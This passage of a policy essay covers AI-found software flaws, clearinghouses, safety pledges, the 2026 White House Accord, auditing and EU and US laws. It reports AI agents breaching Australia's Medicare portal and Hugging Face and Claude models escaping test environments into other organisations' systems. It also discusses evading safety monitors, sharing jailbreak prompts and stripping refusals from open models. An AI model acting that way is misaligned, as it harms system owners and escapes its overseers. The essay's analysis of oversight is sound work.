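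Anthropic agrees that repair is now the bottleneck. A serious flaw takes two weeks on average to patch, and some maintainers have asked the company to send reports more slowly. Businesses patch their own code much faster. In three weeks, customers of another Anthropic security product used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws.

### When the speed of repair matters more than the lag

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a new closed model finds 3,000 serious flaws in widely used software on the day defenders get it, and that users take a month to install each fix. If an open-weight model that can find the same flaws arrives four months after the closed one, only fixes released in the first three months will be installed before it arrives. A seven-month gap would extend that window to six months.

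| Fixes per month (illustrative) | Flaws still exposed after a four-month lag | Flaws still exposed after a seven-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2,700 | 2,400 |
| 500 | 1,500 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0 |

Defenders finish too late with either lag at 100 fixes a month, and in time with either at 1,000. The extra three months affect whether they finish in time only if they make at least 500 but fewer than 1,000 fixes a month. In general, defenders finish in time if they make at least N / (L − d) fixes a month, where N is the number of flaws, L is the lag in months and d is the number of months users take to install a fix.

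The maintainers on Anthropic's dashboard are relatively slow to patch, completing about 100 fixes a month across hundreds of projects. A rule that delayed open-weight models by three months would not help them much by itself. Paying more people to write and test patches would help more, and would also make any delay more useful.

The example overstates the problem by treating all flaws as equally dangerous. Sorting them accurately by danger would help a great deal. If only 300 of the 3,000 would let an attacker do serious damage, and maintainers fixed those first, 100 fixes a month would be just enough even with the shorter lag.

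Developers of open-weight models can also give defenders early access, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3, but they have to leave time to fix vulnerabilities before publishing the weights. Moonshot allowed twelve days for K3.1 Pro, less than the two weeks it takes on average to write a patch for a serious vulnerability.

### A national clearinghouse

The June order also required the government to set up a clearinghouse for software flaws that AI finds. The clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, opened in July under the Treasury, with help from the Department of War and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Companies send reports through an existing system at Carnegie Mellon University. Software there removes duplicates and ranks the reports, and the university's analysts contact whoever maintains the faulty program. The agencies are supposed to help get the fixes to critical infrastructure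 operators.

Gold Eagle could help with both open and closed models, because a flaw needs the same fix whichever model finds it. But Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) reports many doubts about it. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, thinks a clearinghouse that checks reports and sends fixes to the right people would be valuable. But she doubts that the university has enough analysts, and without them reports could wait for weeks or months. A database of unfixed flaws would also be an attractive target for a hostile government.

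Alex Stamos, the security chief of the AI coding security company Corridor, sees no need for the project. Congress had already given CISA the job of warning people about flaws, and he would restore the staff and partnerships that the agency has lost under the Trump administration. CISA helped run Gold Eagle, but by October it was missing from the government's next AI security project, according to Geller (2026), in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*.

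At least three industry groups have started separate coordination projects, so someone who finds a flaw now has to work out whom to tell first. The government's best contribution is probably to tell hospitals and utilities which patches to install first. It knows more than any company about what foreign hackers are after, and speed matters because attackers can now use AI to turn a newly discovered flaw into a working attack within minutes.

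### Warnings between companies and governments

Developers also need to warn each other about their models, because a prompt that gets round one model's safeguards may well work on a rival's. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry-funded nonprofit, has had an agreement to share such warnings since March 2025. Its director, Meserole (2026), told a congressional hearing that the Forum's six members were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

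The Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing agreement covers weaknesses in models, attempts to steal or manipulate them, and abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons. The Forum's *Progress Update* reports that members have exchanged collections of prompts that defeat safeguards. They have also used the agreement to work out how models should answer questions that could help with either research or an attack. The Forum plans to try sharing information with frontier developers outside its membership.

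Sharing warnings works better for closed models, because their developers can block a new way around their safeguards for every user the same day. Warnings about dangerous abilities are still useful to open developers before they release a model, but none of the Chinese companies that make the leading open models belongs to the Forum. Hugging Face, which could act on a warning about a particular download, is not a member either.

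Governments mostly hear from companies informally. Frontier Model Forum (2026) describes a developer briefing an agency about a new ability or early test results, on terms that both sides find useful. Companies also publish reports on misuse, including at least seven from OpenAI between February 2024 and June 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025). Incident reporting, as the Frontier Model Forum defines it, is stricter: information goes only from the company to an authority, within a set time after something has gone wrong.

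A case in Australia shows why the deadline for warnings matters. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and the government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". Three months is far too long, because a portal's owner needs to know within days at most to check what the intruder reached and close the gap before someone else uses it.

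The voluntary arrangements were poorly suited to this case because Glasswing and Gold Eagle deal with software flaws, the Forum passes warnings among its members, and OpenAI's testing agreement is with the American government. Australia needed a promise from OpenAI to tell victims and their governments within a fixed number of days, or a law requiring it to do so. Neither would have helped if the agent had run on a downloaded model. Australia would then have had to rely on its own logs or on a company hosting the model.

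In the second case, Anthropic and OpenAI told the US government, before telling the public, that they had found weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that protects bank transfers and private messages. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), published on 5 December, they said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. They had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping develop new attacks.

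Days earlier, The New York Times had reported that the NSA wanted both companies to pause this research and leave further work to a small team coordinating with the agency, according to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026). The companies' statement announced no pause. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research, arguing that nobody can assume discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies.

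Goldwasser's point is strong if open-weight models are only months behind closed ones. Secrecy would then last only a few months, while replacing a weak encryption method in every device that uses it can take years. Keeping the details secret makes sense while experts prepare replacements, but those experts need to know what is broken. The NSA may be slow to tell them, because it breaks other countries' codes as well as protecting American ones.

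### The legal risks of sharing

Competitors who exchange warnings risk breaking antitrust law. If six developers discussed a dangerous ability and then all held back the same kind of product, a customer might accuse them of agreeing not to compete. The Frontier Model Forum worked with its members' lawyers to define what they could share, according to its *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. The Forum also has rules to protect trade secrets, because a detailed warning about a model can reveal how its developer built or tested it.

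In the United States, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 shields companies from lawsuits over sharing information about cyber threats and defences, according to *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), from the law firm Wiley Rein. The act also offers antitrust protection, confidentiality and some protection from regulators. Companies unsure whether it covers what they do through Gold Eagle may need to secure the same protections by contract.

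The act may soon lapse. Congress extended it past its September expiry date, but the stopgap keeps the liability protections in place only until 11 December 2026 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). Banks and utilities want the protections to last through 2035, but Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Homeland Security committee, will not accept a long renewal without a provision on speech (Roll Call, 2026, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*). A company that finds a flaw in early December therefore cannot be sure what protection it will have when its report is ready.

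Congress also designed the act to address hacking, so its protection is less certain for a developer that warns a rival about a prompt that gets a model to give instructions for growing a pathogen. Extending the protection to other serious AI risks would be an easy improvement, and it need not excuse companies that ignore what they learn. Luta Security wants governments to consider making commercial software vendors liable for their products. A law could protect a company for reporting a flaw and still let customers sue if the company then left it unfixed for a year.

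### Small firms and volunteers

Glasswing reached about 200 organisations, while Anthropic thinks hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will need the most advanced tools. It makes sense to start with the companies whose failure would hurt the most people. But a small software firm outside the programme may not get a comparable model without filters until someone publishes the weights of one, and attackers would get it the same day. Until then, the firm can use weaker closed models, which already find many flaws.

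Volunteer maintainers of open-source software, however, already get more security reports than they can read. Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026) describes AI agents flooding them with reports that lack specific details. The curl project stopped paying for reports to discourage junk, and for about a month it also stopped accepting them through HackerOne, a platform for reporting flaws, according to Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports* (2026). Giving such a project access to a better model may help it write patches, but someone still has to review them.

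Anthropic has begun to support a programme that helps open-source maintainers sort reports. Luta Security wants governments to fund maintainers too, and to require companies that sell closed-source software to spend part of their profits on the open-source code they use. This seems fair, since many of the businesses in early-access programmes depend on code that volunteers repair without pay.

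## Company pledges and outside auditors

Early access, testing agreements and staged release all depend on companies keeping their word. Breaking a voluntary promise is not illegal, so a company needs another reason to comply. Usually, the company makes its promise in public and publishes a safety policy that turns it into specific rules, such as not releasing a model above some level of hacking ability without certain safeguards. An outside auditor then checks whether the company followed the policy. If it did not, it loses something it cares about, such as customers, staff or a lawsuit.

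Companies usually lose little by breaking a safety pledge. A hospital that buys access to a chatbot has little idea whether the developer ran the biology tests it promised, and probably would not change supplier if it learned the tests were skipped. Courts may matter more. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that OpenAI faces a class action over its agents' intrusion into Hugging Face. Plaintiffs in such a case can compare a company's conduct with its published policy. American consumer-protection law also forbids companies to deceive their customers, which could cover a false claim about safety testing. However, a company can avoid both legal risks by promising less.

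Companies write their own policies and can change them. In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its safety policy that lets it adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would announce any such change and first check that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. Stating this openly is better than quietly ignoring the policy, but the strength of OpenAI's commitment now depends partly on whether any competitor releases such a model.

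### The promises of 2023 and 2024

The White House obtained the first major set of pledges in July 2023 from seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Eight more signed that September, and Apple followed in 2024. Under the eight commitments, companies would have insiders and outsiders test their models before release, share information about risks, protect model weights from theft and let outsiders report flaws. They would also label AI-generated content, publish their models' abilities and limits, study social harms, and apply AI to problems such as disease. The promise to protect weights covered only proprietary and unreleased ones, so a company could publish a model's weights without breaking that promise.

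Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all sixteen companies. They turned the eight commitments into a detailed rubric and looked for public evidence that each company had met each item. The average score was 53%, and OpenAI scored highest with 83%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven of the sixteen scored zero.

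The rubric measures disclosure, so a company that guarded its weights well but never wrote about it would also score zero. Some secrecy about security is reasonable, but because the commitments did not require companies to publish proof, outsiders could not tell which companies had kept their promises. Wang and colleagues conclude that future pledges should require companies to disclose how they comply, in a form that others can verify.

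In the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, each company promised to publish a safety policy by the next summit, in February 2025. The policy would set thresholds above which the company would consider a risk intolerable. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the model's risks below those thresholds. Sixteen companies signed at first, and the number later rose to twenty.

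Twelve of the twenty companies had published such a policy by METR's count in 2025. Several developers of open-weight models had not, including France's Mistral AI and China's Z.ai, which had signed as Zhipu, its former name. Z.ai has since helped write the framework by Tse and colleagues, so its absence was not permanent. But the companies that missed the deadline faced no consequences.

A dispute over Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro shows how hard it is even to establish that a company has broken a pledge. Google made the model available in March 2025 but published details of its safety tests only weeks later. That August, sixty British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul promise, according to Time's *60 U.K. Lawmakers Accuse Google of Breaking AI Safety Pledge* (2025). Google said it was meeting its commitments. The Seoul pledge covers transparency but sets no deadline for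 publishing information after a release, and nobody was responsible for deciding whether Google had complied.

### The White House Accord of September 2026

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence asks for more outside checking than either of its predecessors. President Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 together with Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, which belongs to SpaceX. The text is about a page long. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* quotes much of it, including the "four layers of controls and audits" that each company should set up:

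1. Internal controls monitor what the company's models can do and whether they behave as intended, both in training and in use. The controls cover hacking, biological and chemical threats, and should ensure that models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
2. An internal team makes sure that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
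4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from everyone above and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) connects the phrase about hacking with incidents over the summer at three of the signatories, including four in which Anthropic's Claude models left their test environments and got into other organisations' systems.

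The top layer addresses a real problem. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a New York Times report, published on the day of the signing, that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. An internal team that reports only to those executives can do little when they ignore its warnings. If it also reports to a board committee, the executives have to explain themselves to people who can overrule them. How much this helps depends on the company. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of the shareholder votes, so he can remove directors.

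The Accord set no dates, but on 3 December the six companies agreed on some with the White House's AI task force, which had adopted its charter in October (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). The dates in the table come from *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

| Date | What each company will do | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
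| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Its size and powers |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Who qualifies, and when the audit has to end |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical controls | How long the timetable may run |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place | How strict the standards must be |
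| 31 January 2027 | Aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance | Whether the public hears the result |

Oddly, companies will hire their auditors a month before they must have standards for the auditors to apply. This could work well if the auditors help make the standards precise enough to test, but an auditor who drafts a standard should not also judge whether it was good enough. The standards are also "internal", according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, so six companies could adopt six different minimums. The same statement says the companies "will aim" to have the board committee meet, which is weaker than a promise.

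No penalty applies to a company that misses a date or fails its audit, which PYMNTS criticized in the headline *AI Giants Sign Safety Pact With No Teeth* (2026). Trump called the Accord "morally binding". House Speaker Mike Johnson spoke of "consequences" for companies that fall short, but Gold and Talcott (2026), in *Trump, Johnson preview a new AI self-policing pact*, found it unclear who would impose them. Trump also said he was considering a ten-person board to police the safety of AI tools, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

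Regulation and legal liability are two ways to penalize companies that break their pledges. The Accord says it may eventually make sense to turn its measures into laws or regulations, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei called the Accord only "a start". Duball reports that Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, a research institute on technology and society, wants robust legal liability along with regulation. In the meantime, the Accord could make liability more effective, because a written audit report that a company ignored would be strong evidence against it in court. This also gives companies a reason to hire auditors who write cautious reports.

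The Accord is weaker than the Seoul commitments in one respect. The Seoul signatories promised not to deploy a model whose risks they could not keep below their own thresholds, but none of the Accord's four layers contains a threshold. A company could find a serious problem, record it, tell its board and auditor, start work on a remedy and release the model in the meantime without clearly violating any layer.

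### What an auditor needs

To find out whether a company's monitoring catches a misbehaving model, an auditor has to see the monitor's logs, interview the people who run it, and ideally test whether it can be evaded. A polished summary is a poor substitute for this access. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, adds that oversight depends on records made at the time of the events. If a company reconstructs its reasons for a model's release six months afterward, an auditor can check only whether the account is consistent.

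The Accord does not ensure that auditors are independent. Companies choose and pay their own auditors, and the Accord does not define who qualifies or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes a firm that helps a developer design its safety controls, then audits them within a narrow scope and issues a favourable report. Nothing in the Accord prevents this. Desai wants auditors to disclose their commercial ties before they start, state what they left out, and submit their work to independent review. Desai runs a company that sells such audits and would gain from rules that favour established auditors, but anyone can confirm the gap by reading the Accord.

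Auditors also need a standard to audit against. Financial auditors have detailed rules about when a company may count a sale as revenue, but AI auditors have very few comparable rules. Krywko observes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that the systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. Parts of a standard exist for products already in use. Desai points to a joint offering from AICPA, the American accountants' professional body, and the company AIUC, which combines a standard examination of a firm's security controls with quarterly technical tests of its AI agents.

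An auditor with no right to publish can report its findings only to the people who paid for them. Under the Accord, audit reports go to the board committee, and its four layers don't mention the public or the government. Full publication would be unwise, since a detailed account of how to evade a company's monitoring would help people do so. The auditor could instead publish its conclusions, its confidence in them and the scope of the audit, and give the details to the company and a government body such as CAISI.

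Under the Accord, auditors also assess whether the controls are "operating as intended", which is fairly easy. Judging whether the controls are sufficient is much harder. For example, if a company sets up a monitor to read one in ten of its agents' sessions and it reliably does so, an auditor can truthfully say that it operates as intended, even if most of the trouble is in the sessions it doesn't read.

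### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

In October 2026, METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* examined the report's argument that, as of July, Anthropic's models posed a low risk of causing a catastrophe through misalignment. A model is misaligned when it pursues aims its developer did not intend.

METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right about the low risk, mainly because the models were not capable enough to do such harm. It gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

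If the methods would give the same reassuring result for a safe model and a dangerous one, the result is little evidence of safety, however carefully the company followed its procedure. METR could form an opinion from what it knew about the models' abilities, but neither METR nor Anthropic could show that the models had no harmful aims.

The review met some of an auditor's four needs well and others badly. METR had better access than the public, including to examples that Anthropic withheld from the published version. Those examples led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An outside reader of the public report would have been too optimistic, which is a good argument for letting auditors see what the public cannot. Because the examples were withheld, the public has to trust METR about them.

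METR, a nonprofit, has generally declined payment from AI companies for its evaluations, so it does not depend on Anthropic's fees, but it still needs Anthropic's goodwill because a company that dislikes a review can refuse access for the next one. METR still published criticism, and Anthropic let it. This is encouraging, though it shows only how one company treated one reviewer.

METR assessed Anthropic's claim that the risk was "low", but the review's main weakness was that no outside body had defined how low the risk of catastrophe has to be before a company may go ahead. METR's earlier review of gpt-oss had a clearer standard because OpenAI's safety policy defined the danger level in question.

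Timing was also a problem, because METR published its review on 20 October and the claim it reviewed concerned July. An argument that models are safe because they lack certain abilities stops holding when a more capable model arrives, and in 2026 one can arrive within three months. Auditors who rely on this argument need to repeat their work for every major model, preferably before release. An annual audit, like a financial audit, would usually describe models that the company had already replaced.

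It is unclear how the same findings would count under the Accord. The monitoring might well have been operating as intended. A board committee that received METR's review could demand better methods, or it could note that the reviewer agreed the risk was low and move on.

### Licensed private verifiers

Several proposals would use the expertise of private auditors while giving a government control over them. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) suggests that governments set target outcomes, such as a maximum acceptable rate of some harm, and license private firms to achieve them. Each AI developer would have to hire a licensed firm, which would work out the detailed rules and check that the developer followed them. The licensed firms would compete to find cheaper and better methods. The government would need to know whether the firms were achieving the outcomes it set, but not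 how to test a frontier model.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* proposes a voluntary scheme in which a government body would authorise private organisations to certify developers. In return, certified developers would get protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of their models. The nonprofit Fathom has promoted a related idea under the name "independent verification organisations", and SB 813, a California bill of 2025, would have given certified developers a similar defence in court.

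Giving certified developers legal protection would add a penalty that voluntary pledges lack, because a developer that lost its certificate would also lose that protection. But people harmed by misuse of a certified model would find it harder to get compensation, and if the certificate turned out to mean little, they would have given up their claims for nothing.

The main objection is that verifiers would compete to be lenient. A developer that can choose its verifier will tend to choose a lenient one, and there are few customers. If only the six signatories of the Accord bought audits, a verifier that lost one of them would lose a sixth of the market. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) argues that careful auditors need protection from being undercut by careless ones.

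Good evidence on outside auditing comes from another industry. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with 473 plants. Under the existing system, auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For a random half of the plants, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and sent other people to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year they also paid these auditors more for accuracy. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants then polluted less.

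AI companies could adopt the first two changes fairly easily. The six signatories could pay into a common fund, and CAISI or another public body could assign the auditors. Repeating measurements is harder than it was for pollution inspectors, who knew how to measure chimney smoke, because nobody can yet reliably measure a model's intentions. A second team could still rerun hacking tests or check whether a monitor catches planted misbehaviour.

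A rough calculation with invented numbers shows why rechecking matters. Suppose a verifier could win two more clients by being lenient, together worth $10 million a year, but would lose a licence worth $40 million if caught. Leniency is profitable unless the government has more than a one-in-four chance of discovering it each year. A government that waited for a disaster to expose a bad verifier would have a much lower chance, because a lax verifier can go many years without one. Random rechecks raise the chance. The government could also increase the penalty, for instance by withdrawing legal protection from every developer the verifier had certified, which would give developers a reason to prefer strict verifiers.

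The way the government pays verifiers can also make them less effective. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) presents a mathematical model of a market of private regulators. In the model, if regulators are rewarded only for catching unsafe behaviour, companies adjust to how closely the regulators are watching. The regulators then catch less and have little reason to invest in better methods. *Both Eyes Open* recommends paying regulators by default and withholding the payment when they miss something they should have found, which again requires somebody to find out what they missed.

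Licensing verifiers would spare a public body most of the routine work, but the body would still need some testing skill of its own, as Zelikow and colleagues argued for government evaluators.

### What an audit can cover for open weights

The Accord fits open-weight models poorly. It asks companies to monitor their models during deployment, but once a developer publishes the weights, others do much of the deploying. Some important open-weight developers also did not sign it, including Amazon, whose Ergo led the American open-weight models on Raschka's index in early December, and Moonshot. No other Chinese company signed either. Meta, OpenAI, Google and Nvidia, which have all published weights, did sign.

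An auditor can still examine everything that happens before publication. It can inspect a sample of the training data to see whether a filter for dangerous biology worked, and check that the company fine-tuned the model for harm in testing as thoroughly as it said. It can also confirm that the company protected the weights from theft until the release date and that the people who approved the release had seen the results. These checks matter more than they do for a closed model, because the company cannot act on a finding that arrives after release. An annual audit would therefore be of little use, and the Accord would serve open models better if it required a completed audit before each release of a frontier model's weights.

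Users can more easily check that they have the version an auditor tested when a model is open. The developer of a closed model can change it after an audit, and customers may not notice. An auditor of an open model can publish a digital fingerprint of the exact file it tested, which anyone who downloads the weights can compare with their own copy. Outsiders can also repeat the tests without the company's permission, so a lenient auditor runs a greater risk of embarrassment. Moonshot measured K3.1 Pro's hacking skills itself, but any competent laboratory can now measure them again. Outsiders cannot reconstruct the training data or the decisions behind the release from the weights, so an auditor with inside access is most valuable for examining those.

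No auditor can certify how people will use copies of an open model, or how further training will change them. A certificate for an open model should therefore name the date, the file and the kinds of tampering that the auditor tried. Withdrawing the certificate would not affect the copies, but the risk of losing legal protection might make the developer more careful before it publishes.

Partnership on AI's *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*, published in October 2023, is the most developed attempt at a standard that covers both open and closed models. Several large technology companies founded the nonprofit in 2016, and it also includes academics, campaign groups and media organisations. A developer selects its model's capability, from narrow to frontier, and its planned type of release, from internal use to open access. It then receives the relevant guidelines from a set of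 22, which cover research, release, monitoring and wider social effects. The guidelines include outside evaluation, incident reporting, documentation for people who build on the model, and support for outsiders who want to inspect the model or its training data.

For frontier models, the guidance advises developers to begin with staged release and restricted access, and to consider open availability once they have shown they can manage the risks. Thinking Machines and Tse et al. proposed something similar three years later. Companies and their critics agreed on this staged approach in 2023, which suggests it is less controversial than the public argument about open weights makes it seem.

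*Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, published by Partnership on AI in 2024, grew out of a workshop with GitHub, the main platform for sharing software. It divides the work of reducing risk among an open model's developer, those who adapt it, the services that host it and the companies that build products on it. Audits could follow the same division. The developer's auditor would examine the training data and the tests before release, while a hosting company's auditor would separately examine whether the company checks customers' identities and acts on reports of abuse. Most people have to rent access to a model as large as K3.1 Pro, so audits of hosting companies would cover many of its users.

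Neither document is yet specific enough for an auditor to judge whether a company has met it. "Conduct external model evaluations" is good advice, but it does not specify how many evaluators are needed, how much time they need or what result should stop a release. The four practices that Paskov and colleagues set out for testing open-weight models are a more promising basis for a standard, because the researchers could check whether real developers had followed each one.

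## Codes and laws that build on company practice

A developer that ignores Partnership on AI's guidance breaks no law. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI includes many of the same measures, but it details how developers can meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. The European Commission can fine companies that fail to meet those duties.

### The European Code of Practice

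The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers of models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones, to evaluate them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. It leaves the details, such as which tests to run and what result is good enough, to a code of practice, which is easier to update than a law.

Thirteen independent experts, mostly academics, led the drafting of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. About a thousand people from companies, universities, campaign groups and governments commented on successive drafts, and the model developers also met separately with the experts. The European Commission published the final text in July 2025. Many of its measures resemble the safety policies that the leading companies had already published, though the companies didn't control the text.

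The Code's chapters on transparency and copyright apply to general-purpose models of every size. Its longest chapter, on safety and security, applies only to models with systemic risk. Their developers agree to do the following:

1. Write a safety framework that defines unacceptable levels of risk, and send it to the Commission's AI Office.
2. Assess each model for at least four dangers: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; help with cyberattacks; loss of human control; and harmful manipulation.
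3. Release the model only if the remaining risks are acceptable under the framework.
4. Bring in outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company cannot find anyone qualified.
5. Give the AI Office a report on the model and the reasons for releasing it.
6. Report serious incidents within set times, ranging from two days for disruption of critical infrastructure to fifteen days for some other serious harms.

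Companies had already promised the first and third of these in Seoul. Europe added an official recipient for the documents and a deadline for reporting incidents. A company whose agent broke into a European health portal would probably have five days to report it, whereas Australia waited three months to hear about the Medicare breach.

Signing the Code gives a company a recognised way to show that it meets the Act's duties. The company can still be fined, but the Commission can count good adherence in its favour when setting the penalty. A company that doesn't sign has the same duties, but has to demonstrate compliance another way and can expect more questions. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, which would be €1.2 billion for a company with a turnover of €40 billion.

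Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and France's Mistral AI were among the first to sign the Code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused, saying that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. No Chinese developer was on the original list. Mistral's signature shows that a developer of open-weight models can accept the Code, but most of the companies behind the leading open models of 2025 did not sign it.

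The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, evaluate a model itself, order a company to restrict or withdraw a model, and impose fines. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. In December 2026 the enforcement powers were four months old, so how companies behave under a real threat of fines is still mostly guesswork. Ordering a withdrawal will be much less effective for open-weight models, because the developer can delete only its own copies.

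### The open-source exemption and where it ends

The AI Act treats some open models more leniently. If a developer publishes the weights and basic information about the model under a free and open-source licence, it doesn't have to prepare technical documentation for regulators or for companies that build on the model. The developer must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, so the exemption is narrow.

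Under the European Commission's guidelines, a model with open weights qualifies for the AI Act's open-source exemptions only if its licence lets people use, change and share it without restrictions such as a ban on commercial use. Meta's Llama licences would fail this test because they required very large companies to ask for separate permission.

A developer loses the exemption if its model has systemic risk. The Act presumes such risk when a developer uses more than 10^25 operations, or basic calculations, to train the model. Researchers usually estimate this number with a simple formula:

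training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. For each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. For a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, the estimate is

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25

This is 3.6 times the threshold, so the developer would have to meet the full set of safety duties even if it gave the model away. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, was almost exactly this size.

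Many newer models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those count in the formula. DeepSeek-V3, an open model from the end of 2024, had 671 billion parameters but used 37 billion per token. With 14.8 trillion training tokens, the estimate is about 3.3 × 10^24, a third of the threshold. Counting all 671 billion parameters would wrongly give about 6 × 10^25, well above the threshold. So a developer can build a strong open model and keep the exemption by designing it efficiently.

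This is becoming harder at the frontier. A model with three trillion parameters that used 2% of them for each token would cross the threshold after training on about 28 trillion tokens. Crossing it creates only a presumption of systemic risk, which the developer can contest. The Commission can also designate a smaller model that poses systemic risk, and officials will need that power if they want to regulate models by the danger they pose instead of their size.

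The Act hardly applies to people who strip safeguards from open models. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model takes on its developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation. For the 400-billion-parameter model, that would be 1.2 × 10^25 operations, and removing its refusals would take a tiny fraction of this. The original developer therefore has to deal with the danger in advance, which is a good reason for its risk assessment to include hostile fine-tuning.

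The Code accommodates open release by requiring developers to protect a model's weights from theft only until they publish them. It also exempts models less capable than one that anyone can already download. Both rules are reasonable for security, but the second has a familiar weakness of judging models by marginal risk, because it exempts more closed models as open ones improve.

### California and New York

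California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes companies' voluntary safety policies binding. Large developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. They must also publish a report with each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

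New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar but gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident. The penalty is up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. These penalties are small compared with Europe's. A company that earns tens of billions of dollars could treat them as a business expense, and being caught in a false statement about safety would probably hurt it more than the penalty.

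California's law specifies little about what the framework must contain, so a cautious lawyer will advise a company to promise little. The company may also weaken its framework later if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. OpenAI's clause about relaxing its safeguards when a rival does the same would therefore be lawful. The statute usefully stops a company from quietly ignoring its policy, but it doesn't set a required level of safety.

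Neither state exempts open-weight models. Under California's law, making a model available for others to use, modify or copy counts as deploying it, so publishing weights does too. But the law applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European threshold, so the 400-billion-parameter model would not be covered. The full duties also apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

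A revenue threshold protects small companies from paperwork, but it works better for closed models than for open ones. A company that sells access to a popular model will soon earn $500 million, while a well-funded company that gives its weights away may earn very little, however dangerous the model is. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, its federal proposal of June 2026, partly fixes this by also covering companies that spend more than $1 billion on AI research and development.

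### The federal proposals of 2026

Congress had not passed a comparable law by the end of November 2026. Legislation had largely stalled, according to Stanton (2026) in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, but Democrats will take control of both houses in January and their leaders have called for a bill. They can work from existing drafts.

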